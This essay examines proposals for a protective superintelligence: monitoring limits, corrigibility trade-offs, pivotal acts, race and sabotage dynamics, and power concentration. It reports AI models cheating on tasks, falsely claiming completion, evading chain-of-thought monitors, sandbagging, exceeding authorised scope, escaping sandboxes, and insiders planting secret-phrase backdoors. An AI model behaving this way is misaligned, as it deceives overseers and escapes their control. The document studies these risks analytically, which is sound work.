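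The main limitation is that people already knew how to measure all ten behaviours. If a protective ASI developed a new fault, the agents would have no score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of work to go wrong even if the agents have no hidden goals. People are much worse at judging whether an experiment on today's models reveals anything about an ASI than at checking whether a program runs. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers would tend to make the mistakes those reviewers were least likely to notice.

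AI models already make misleading claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

They also worry about how people would combine the results. Suppose three studies find that a defender is safe, and each had a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If the studies were independent, the chance that all three missed it would be

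0.1³ = 0.001

or one in 1,000. But if copies of the same AI carried out all three studies and shared a blind spot, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Different human teams share some blind spots too, but probably fewer than copies of one model.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on questions that people can check and hope that the agents' good judgement carries over to harder ones, or they could split the hard questions into parts that people can check. Both approaches have unsolved problems. Scientist AI might do better, because its builders want it to keep track of several theories instead of trying to please a reviewer. But its evidence about ASI would also have to come from weaker systems.

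### MIRI's case for wrong goals

MIRI, the non-profit behind the draft treaty, thinks present methods would produce an ASI with the wrong goals. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI writes that human extinction is the expected outcome of building an ASI with anything like today's methods and understanding. It argues that solving a long problem is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. For example, an AI that spends months tracking a rogue system must keep choosing actions that bring it closer to success and find ways around obstacles. It would therefore behave as if it had a goal, whether or not its developers meant to give it one.

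*The problem* (2025), a version of the essay posted on LessWrong, adds that most goals an ASI could have would be very bad for people, and that most worlds it might try to create would have no room for human life. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

The proportion of bad goals among all possible goals doesn't show how likely an AI is to have a bad goal after training, because developers don't choose its goals at random. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are nonsense, but most books are not, because writers don't choose letters at random. However, developers can only reward behaviour, and an AI with a bad goal may behave well throughout its training, so good behaviour during training doesn't show how likely a bad goal is either.

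Some readers who take MIRI's argument seriously are more hopeful. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* agrees with much of the argument and strongly supports building an off switch, but puts more hope in strategies that don't require a long halt to AI progress. Another reader, commenting on *The problem*, thinks an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if researchers had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before superintelligence arrived. Starting from MIRI's 90 per cent, that would still leave a 30 per cent chance.

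MIRI's estimate is about present methods, so it does not apply directly to Scientist AI. But MIRI's point about goals would apply if someone turned Scientist AI into an agent and gave it a long, difficult task.

### What the models of 2026 show

Existing models can show whether developers are getting better at controlling more capable systems, though not what an ASI would want. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was more capable and apparently better behaved, so capability and behaviour can improve together.

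But Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Forkast reports that a measure of how well the model controls its written reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra.

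This makes the lower number of flags harder to interpret. Suppose the monitors caught 80 of 100 cases of misbehaviour by Sol, but only 40 of 80 by Astra. Flags would have halved, although misbehaviour had fallen by only a fifth. Nobody has shown that this happened. OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring.

Future models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which can do more of its reasoning internally instead of in words. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted OpenAI to lead the industry toward a standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

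OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

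A protective ASI would face an extreme form of this difficulty. A rogue AI would deliberately put obstacles in its way, and the defender would have to overcome them while respecting every limit its owners had set. OpenAI's tests did catch the fault, and the company gave up a product launch because of it. But the tests might have missed the fault in a model that was better at hiding it.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes these documents will become full safety cases, but considers that an aspiration for now because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Its guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of agents' activity and an alert system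 that can automatically pause a run. They also recommend hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders, since the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, so a safety case for a protective ASI would also have to cover its use.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) admits that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore concludes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of isolated environments to find weak points. A protective ASI could be trained and tested this way at first, but it would have to leave isolation to fight a rogue AI on the world's networks. People would then be relying on its goals and on their ability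 to correct it.

### Should people be able to overrule it?

Making a defender corrigible would be hard. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains that most goals give an agent a reason to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. A defender would have another reason to resist, because a rogue AI would probably send it fake shutdown orders and its builders would have to train it to be suspicious of them. If it became too suspicious, it might ignore a real order.

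Corrigibility would have costs even if it worked perfectly. Waiting for human approval would slow the defender down, and whoever held the controls could misuse them. A rogue AI could also attack the people who held them. Suppose any one of five officials can switch the defender off, and the rogue AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of fooling each of them. The chance that it fools at least one is

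1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent.

If three of the five have to agree, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if the defender went wrong, people would have to find and convince three officials before they could stop it.

The best reply to the problem of speed is that people can keep the power to stop a defender without approving each action in advance. OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A defender that took 1,000 actions a second would take 35,000 more in that time. If people needed ten minutes to notice a mistake, it would have taken another 600,000 before they gave the instruction. Such a delay might be acceptable for reversible actions but not for permanent ones.

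OpenAI's method also works on computers that OpenAI controls. A defender might need to run in many places so that a rogue AI could not destroy it with a single attack, but this would also make it harder for its owners to stop.

A defender that nobody could overrule would avoid these problems. It would never wait for permission, its owners could not turn it against their enemies, and a rogue AI could not trick an official into switching it off. But a mistake in the defender's goals would be permanent. If its only goal was to prevent a rogue ASI, it might stop all computer research forever, and nobody could correct it even if this was not what they had wanted.

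Supporters of such a defender could reply that its builders should give it a narrow job and an end date. For example, it could act only against AIs that copy themselves without permission, and delete itself after two years. Setting these limits in advance would replace some later corrections and reduce the damage from many mistakes. But the defender would still have to interpret its instructions, and if its goals were wrong, it might find a way to ignore the end date.

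The choice between the two depends mainly on how likely the defender's goals are to be wrong. Call that probability *p*. Let *c* be the share of such mistakes that people would notice and correct in time, and let *k* be the extra risk that the controls create through delay, misuse or trickery. A defender that people can't overrule has a risk of *p*. One that they can overrule has a risk of roughly *p*(1 − *c*) + *k*, so the controls are worth having if

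*p* × *c* > *k*.

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the defender's goals are wrong and people would correct half of the mistakes, the controls are worth having as long as they add less than 10 percentage points of risk. If the chance of wrong goals is only 0.1 per cent, they are worth having only if they add less than 0.05 points. An uncorrectable defender therefore makes sense only if its builders are almost certain that its goals are right. The evidence available in 2026 does not justify that certainty, so anyone who builds a protective ASI soon should make it corrigible and accept that it would be slower and that someone might misuse it.

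Corrigibility is useful only while people can recognise the defender's mistakes. If the defender became so much more capable than its overseers that they could not tell its good decisions from its bad ones, *c* would fall towards zero, and the controls would add risk without removing any. The builders should then leave the defender switched off unless they had other strong assurance that its goals were right.

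## Stopping other projects by force, and the race this invites

Suppose the builders of a defensive ASI were sure of its goals, and it did exactly what they wanted. It could repair software and hunt down escaped AIs, but another company or country could still build a rogue one. The builders would then be tempted to use their ASI to stop every other project.

### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that somebody would have to perform a "pivotal act", a single large task that stops anyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

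He argues that as chips and algorithms spread, weaker and weaker groups become able to build a dangerous AGI. He says that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leaders all agreed to hold back, they would only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. In his view, building a system too weak to be dangerous wouldn't help either, because it couldn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

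His example of an act that would be strong enough is to "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines that find and destroy the world's AI chips. He does not advocate this, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to test safety proposals because it slightly overestimates the power a developer would need. If a method could not align an AI capable of destroying all the chips, he thinks it probably could not align one capable of stopping the next developer.

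Yudkowsky also claims that no weak AI could stop other projects. If a harmless AI could do this, people probably could already, and they can't, because their rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. An AI that improved public debate might be useful, but it wouldn't stop the next developer.

The AI would therefore have to be capable of killing everyone and choose not to. Its builders could not practise repeatedly, because people would notice the first failed attempt to destroy their chips. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that stopped other projects with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Governments would be unlikely to accept those odds for their citizens.

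Destroying the chips would not be enough, because every government would treat the builders as enemies and start rebuilding its chip factories. To prevent this, the AI would have to hold off the world's armies and keep watch for years, which is closer to governing the world than to a single act. A pivotal act is appealing because its builders need to align an AI for only one task, but this task could require almost everything an ASI can do.

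### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2022. He agrees that AGI could kill everyone, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. But he denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore shut down the others by force. He uses "force" to mean hacking rivals' computers, destroying their hardware, running AI-written campaigns to close them down, or threatening to do any of these.

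He argues that much of the harm would come before the AGI existed. A company would have to hold this intention for years, and other people would find out because staff leave and talk. Rival developers would fear for their property, and for their lives if an attack on their hardware went wrong. They would hurry to build an AGI first and take more risks to do it. Other institutions, including some that might have caught the company's mistakes, would stop cooperating with it.

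The plan would also damage the company from within. It would have to hire people willing to attack outsiders, and they would trust each other less as the company grew. One of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. If the company succeeded, its staff would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop them, just when they most needed to check whether the AI was safe.

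Some defenders of pivotal acts reply that a careful team could simply compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting. This works less well when several teams make the comparison, because the most confident one acts first. Suppose that five teams each have an unsafe AI, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its AI safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

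1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

Critch would rather have many institutions reach the same outcome by legitimate means, which he calls a pivotal process. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will have alarming capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He wants humanity to be able to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AGI developers to plan it.

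One example he imagines is an "AI immune system". The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts. Others would have less reason to panic because no one would be changing the whole world alone.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague.

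Other critics of the plan pointed out that governments have not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Banning it should be easier than banning AGI, since everyone understands plagues and far less money is at stake. One answer is that an AI able to overthrow a government would threaten states much more directly than a virus laboratory does, so states might react more strongly.

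Yudkowsky is right that a network able to disable any computer would be coercive no matter who ran it. But if several parliaments had to approve the network, there would be more chances to catch a mistake, and rivals would have less reason to race. Timing is a bigger problem for Critch's proposal. If a second AGI could follow the first within months, governments would need to have built most of the network before either existed. Critch's objection to private pivotal acts would still hold even if governments started too late for his alternative to work.

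### How a defensive project feeds a race

People who think a rogue ASI is coming can argue that careful people must build a protective one first. Their rivals can make the same argument and cite the first group's project as evidence.

Suppose an American project needs 12 months to build a protective ASI and plans to spend another 12 testing it. China learns of this and starts its own project, which also needs 12 months to build an ASI but plans only 6 months of testing. To finish first, the Americans cut their testing to 5 months. China then cuts its testing to 4. After a few more rounds, neither side tests its ASI, although both wanted to.

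In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials in such a race might accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of that at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times as high. If two projects each took a 10 per cent risk independently, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 per cent.

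More projects also mean more copies to steal. If each project has a 5 per cent chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft over three years is 14 per cent with one project and 46 per cent with four. A thief could turn a stolen copy into the rogue AI that the projects were supposed to guard against.

Companies were racing before anyone proposed a protective ASI, and they would keep racing if nobody built one. The extra danger from a protective project therefore depends on how much it intensifies the race. A small research programme that studied safe agents and published its results might have little effect, but a government project to build the first ASI would probably have a large one, because every other government would learn from it that ASI was possible and that a rival expected to have it soon.

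### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A threatened government could also try to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers already face this threat from each other, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

If the United States were about to build an ASI, China would be in danger either way. An American loss of control could kill everyone, and a controlled American ASI could leave China at America's mercy. China would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it was finished. If American leaders expected this, they might decide not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

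1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil training runs, make chips fail more often, or steal the model's weights.
3. Openly use cyber attacks against data centres or their power plants.
4. Bomb them.
5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the builders of a superintelligence could protect themselves. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. They specifically oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed. China would have the same reasons to attack a project to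 build a protective ASI.

To keep the standoff from turning into a war, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other and build large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

MAIM has a timing problem that nuclear deterrence mostly avoids. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but MAIM requires a government to act before an ASI exists, while it is still guessing how close its rival is. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI systems doing AI research could fit ten years of progress into one. At that speed, if a government took three months to confirm a threat and respond, its rival would make two and a half years' worth of progress in the meantime.

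Secret sabotage may also fail to deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the attack. But developers who blame a software bug will fix it and carry on. Deterrence works only if they know they were attacked, and an open attack on a nuclear power is much more dangerous than a secret one.

Sabotage could even make the AI less safe. Corrupted training data might ruin a model's safety training but leave its dangerous abilities intact. Stealing the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues put on the second step of their ladder, would leave two governments with a dangerous model.

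Proponents of MAIM accept that it works only between rational governments and is easiest while AI depends on large data centres. If training became cheap enough for a hidden project, rivals would not know what to attack. MAIM also offers little protection once a rogue AI has escaped, since no single data centre would contain it. But a government could bomb a project without believing that MAIM is stable, so the builders of a protective ASI should plan for an attack even if they reject the theory.

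### Would anyone believe it was for defence?

Even if rivals believed the builders' claim that their ASI was only for defence, they would have reason to worry, because leaders change and the ASI would still be there. Yudkowsky says that nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Similarly, an AI that could find and disable a rogue AI in foreign data centres could probably disable a foreign army's computers.

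A defence against nuclear missiles can threaten other countries, because a country that has one could attack first with less fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. An ASI that protected its owners from every attack would worry their rivals for the same reason.

The builders could better reassure other countries if they gave the ASI a limited job. If it only repaired software, they could publish the repairs for other countries to check and install without having to trust the builders. They could also let inspectors confirm that it had no connection to foreign networks, or give several governments an off switch. But an ASI meant to shut down other countries' laboratories would have to be able to reach them, and inspections confirming that ability would only alarm those countries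 more.

### Could safety measures make the disaster bigger?

An ASI project can also do harm by making AI look safer than it is. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) go further, arguing in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures themselves may be dangerous.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They apply this to AI in four premises:

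1. A serious safety failure will happen. They define this as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we should not make AI safer.

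Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and gets harder as it approaches perfection, while causing damage takes little precision. Even if safety kept up on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would be worse. They admit that they have no decisive answer to the view that one large failure might persuade everyone to stop for good. They also accept that some measures might be worth having because they both prevent failures and limit the damage from them.

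The argument depends heavily on whether the climb ever ends. Suppose that AI gains one unit of power a year until people halt its development, and that the damage from the first failure is the square of its power. Each year there is a 20 per cent chance of a failure, which safety measures would reduce to 10 per cent. The expected damage from the first failure is then:

| When development halts | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
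|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| After 10 years | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Never | 45 | 190 |

With these invented figures, safety measures reduce the expected damage by 30 per cent if development halts after five years, but more than quadruple it if development never halts. Many people who worry about AI want a halt, which would prevent the larger accidents that continued development could bring. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view. Their argument therefore supports stopping development more than it supports neglecting safety.

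They also note that extra height may make no difference once a fall would kill the climber. If AI could already kill everyone, delaying its first failure would be very valuable and might not make that failure any worse.

The argument applies more convincingly to a protective ASI than to most safety work. Manual shutdown controls for power stations, for example, do not make AI any more powerful. But a plausible design for a safe ASI could attract money and persuade cautious governments to build one. If the design then failed to keep the ASI safe, the unsafe system would probably be the most powerful AI in the world.

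### Attempts to slow the race in 2026

Many people inside the AI companies want to escape the race. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Their proposal is close to Critch's idea of a process with many participants.

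By August, the leading companies seemed to have slowed a little. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself.

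OpenAI's pause that month lasted only 11 days. It had stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

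Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every such weakness in its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The pause made OpenAI's systems more secure, but 11 days was far too short to answer the harder questions about its models' goals.

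In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring AI progress by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. To limit progress, companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Textbook perplexity is never below 1, so these figures must use some other scale.

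The measure stays useful longer than most tests, but Pachocki conceded that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. Companies would also need auditors to check each other's figures. Pachocki did not suggest a first limit, and the idea did not bind any company. OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models the same month, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.

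Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would not begin the initial training of its next flagship model until January, at least six weeks later than planned, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better safeguards and alignment first. It had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, which should make the models harder to steal.

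Smaller research projects continued, so the delay would set Anthropic's progress back by less than six weeks. Still, Anthropic made the announcement 11 days after first selling shares to the public, when its new investors might have preferred it to hurry.

Amodei also argued that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace the whole industry (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

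Either kind of limit would also slow down a protective ASI, so, like a ban, it would need enough inspection to catch secret projects.

Fear of China is the usual objection to any American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the output of American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

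This weakens the argument that America must build an ASI before China does, but it is an estimate of what Chinese companies would do under conditions nobody has tried. The Chinese government might spend far more if it believed the United States was pausing only so that it could build a protective ASI in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2025 that voluntary pauses would not hold, because armies want the abilities that make AI dangerous. The record so far is mixed. By early December, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for two months. Anthropic's delay was still in force, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's security by January. Nothing obliged the other companies to wait.

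## Who would control it

In 2026, a few executives decided when their companies would pause and resume training. If one of those companies built a protective ASI, the same people might also decide whom to use it against.

### Why it could overpower a government

To stop any rogue AI, a protective ASI would have to find it on computers in any country, break into them and shut it down, even if the local government was sheltering it. With those abilities, the ASI could also shut down a ministry's computers or cut an army off from its commanders. A defender that could win an open fight against a rogue AI strong enough to overthrow a government could probably overthrow that government too.

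A weaker defender might defeat a rogue AI if governments helped, for example by cutting off the rogue AI's electricity and letting the defender into their networks. Those governments might also be able to defeat the defender if they turned against it. But the defender couldn't stop a rogue AI that a powerful government was protecting.

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of people to obey them. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An ASI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and might refuse an order only if its builders had trained it to. Bengio argued in 2024 that modern democracy developed in a world where no single person could easily defeat a majority of people who could communicate and organise. He thought the first ASI could end that balance.

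In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano warns that a swarm of uncontrolled AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If he is right, a person who controlled a similar swarm could try it too.

### Who might misuse it

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company's leaders could gain this power. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI takes over AI research, a company a few months ahead could end up with a system far more capable than everyone else's. The police and the army would then have to rely on that company's AI, even for protection against the AI itself. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the executive could turn a government's defences against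 that government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons.

Cotra suggests two legal remedies. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep the strongest AI for itself. Applying this rule to a protective ASI would be a mistake, because criminals could buy it. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them to do something else. This remedy looks more useful, although a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law.

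Heads of government may be more dangerous than company executives. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. More than half of that risk involves a head of government, and only about 8 of the 23 percentage points come from company leaders acting without a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. These numbers are mostly guesses, but nonplus's reason for rating companies lower is sensible: a government would probably notice a company on its territory gaining too much power, and could step in.

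A protective ASI would also give a head of government an excuse to attack political opponents. A president who had lost an election could order it to disable the opposition's computers, claim that a rogue AI had infected them, and keep the evidence secret, citing security. Few people outside the project could disprove the claim.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, worries about either companies or governments controlling superintelligence. He told an interviewer in September 2026 that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences could control the country. Even if a company managed to control its AIs, he said, a tiny group would hold more concentrated power than anyone in history. He also warned that nationalising the companies would only move that power to the presidency, as Burg and Jekielek reported in The Epoch Times. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he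 believes the heads of the leading companies fear that whichever rival builds human-level AI first could become a dictator.

Insiders could seize control without holding a position of power. An engineer might add examples to the training data that teach the ASI to obey anyone who uses a secret phrase, or to favour one person whenever a decision is close. Testers who didn't know the phrase would probably never see the ASI misbehave. If the ASI later helped to train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on. A developer could try to prevent this by requiring several people to approve every change to the training, and by having a separate team search the data and the model for hidden instructions. These precautions would be less effective against a chief executive who appointed all of those people.

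Some people would avoid human misuse by leaving the final decisions to the AI, an idea that became a public dispute in late 2026. Mowshowitz opposes it in *Being Against Handoverism*, but he thinks the other plans are worse or unstable, except for not building superintelligence at all. Handing over control would not settle who has power, because somebody would still choose the goals that the AI learned.

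### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio proposed a way to build defensive AI without giving one company or country control of it. Laboratories in several democracies would work on safe AIs more intelligent than any rogue AI. He called this a Plan B in case regulation failed.

The laboratories would be non-profits independent of any government, though governments would mostly fund them. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set their safety rules and perhaps pool their computing power. It would also work with a body representing the whole world, possibly linked to the United Nations, which would set safety standards for every country. The laboratories' rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

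Bengio wanted several laboratories mainly because any one could fail. A member country might stop being a democracy, or a laboratory might create a rogue AI by accident. If the laboratories had shared their progress, the others could oppose it with AIs that were at least as capable. He also expected research to go faster if each group tried its own approach and shared the results. Several governments would have to be involved anyway, because computer viruses cross borders and each country would have to install its own defences.

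This balance between laboratories might fail if attack were much easier than defence. For example, four AIs could each be as intelligent as a fifth and still be unable to stop it from releasing a plague.

Bengio ruled out running the laboratories for profit because investors would expect them to win customers. A company that made an important discovery would keep it from its competitors, and might then get so far ahead that nobody could stop its AI if it went wrong. The company would also have a reason to choose riskier designs, because an AI that can't act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses.

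Government funding is also risky, because a government might want to use the AI for its military or against its political opponents. Bengio wanted the member countries to negotiate the funding together and rule out such uses. He preferred democracies partly because few people around a dictator can correct the dictator's mistakes. He compared a dictator to a machine-learning system that uses only one explanation of its data, and a democracy to one that weighs all of them. A democracy would lose some of this advantage if the laboratory were secret, because few citizens would know enough about its work to object.

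The laboratories would share their research with each other but keep capability advances secret from everyone else. They would also keep many defensive methods secret so that a rogue AI could not plan around them. Bengio thought they should probably share some safety methods with all countries, including non-democratic ones, along with useful applications such as new medicines. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) described the work on countermeasures as classified. He suggested that the members might be the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

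Safety methods would be hard to share without also sharing capabilities. Bengio acknowledged in 2024 that a better guardrail has to predict harm better, which takes a more capable AI. A laboratory that published its guardrail design might therefore help others build a more dangerous system.

No group of governments appears to have set up the network. Bengio suggested it again in 2024. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he argued that the world should manage advanced AI as a public good and that concentration of power is one of the three main dangers of advanced AI. LawZero resembles one of the proposed laboratories because it is a non-profit trying to build a safe AI. But it is a single organisation, and it has published its main safety argument.

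The plan has also become harder to carry out. In 2023 Bengio expected a rogue AI's makers to rely on published research, so a network that kept its methods secret could hope to stay ahead of them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a leading company. To be sure of matching a rogue system from such a company, the network would have to catch up with the leading companies, which already have the chips and many of the experts.

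### Four ways to organise the project

Nobody has built an ASI under any of these arrangements, so a comparison is partly guesswork.

| | Speed | Secrecy | Resistance to capture | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single company | Fastest | Few sites, but weak security | Poor: a few executives decide | Poor: nobody elected them |
| National project | Fast once the government has the companies' help | Best | Poor against the head of government | Good at home, poor abroad |
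| Joint international project | Slow: needs a treaty first | Fair: one site, but staff from many countries | Good, unless the host country seizes the site | Best if rivals join |
| Bengio's network | Slow to start | Worst: many sites | Good if no laboratory can act alone | Good among members, poor elsewhere |

A company would be fastest because it would not have to negotiate with anyone or move any chips. But a finished protective ASI might be stored for years before anyone needed it, and someone could steal it during that time. Christiano thinks that if a leading company built a very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques behind it, would leak or be stolen (reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

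A national project could have military guards and staff with security clearances. In 2024 Bengio thought outright nationalisation unlikely and suggested a partnership, in which companies would do the most advanced work under government protection and sell safe products based on it. This would be quicker and improve security. However, it would bring together a head of government and a leading AI company, which nonplus estimates is one of the two most likely routes to a seizure of power.

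The main weakness of company control is legitimacy. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa ask why the pace of such dangerous work should depend on the judgement of firms that gain from moving first. Even Sam Altman warned in September that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*.

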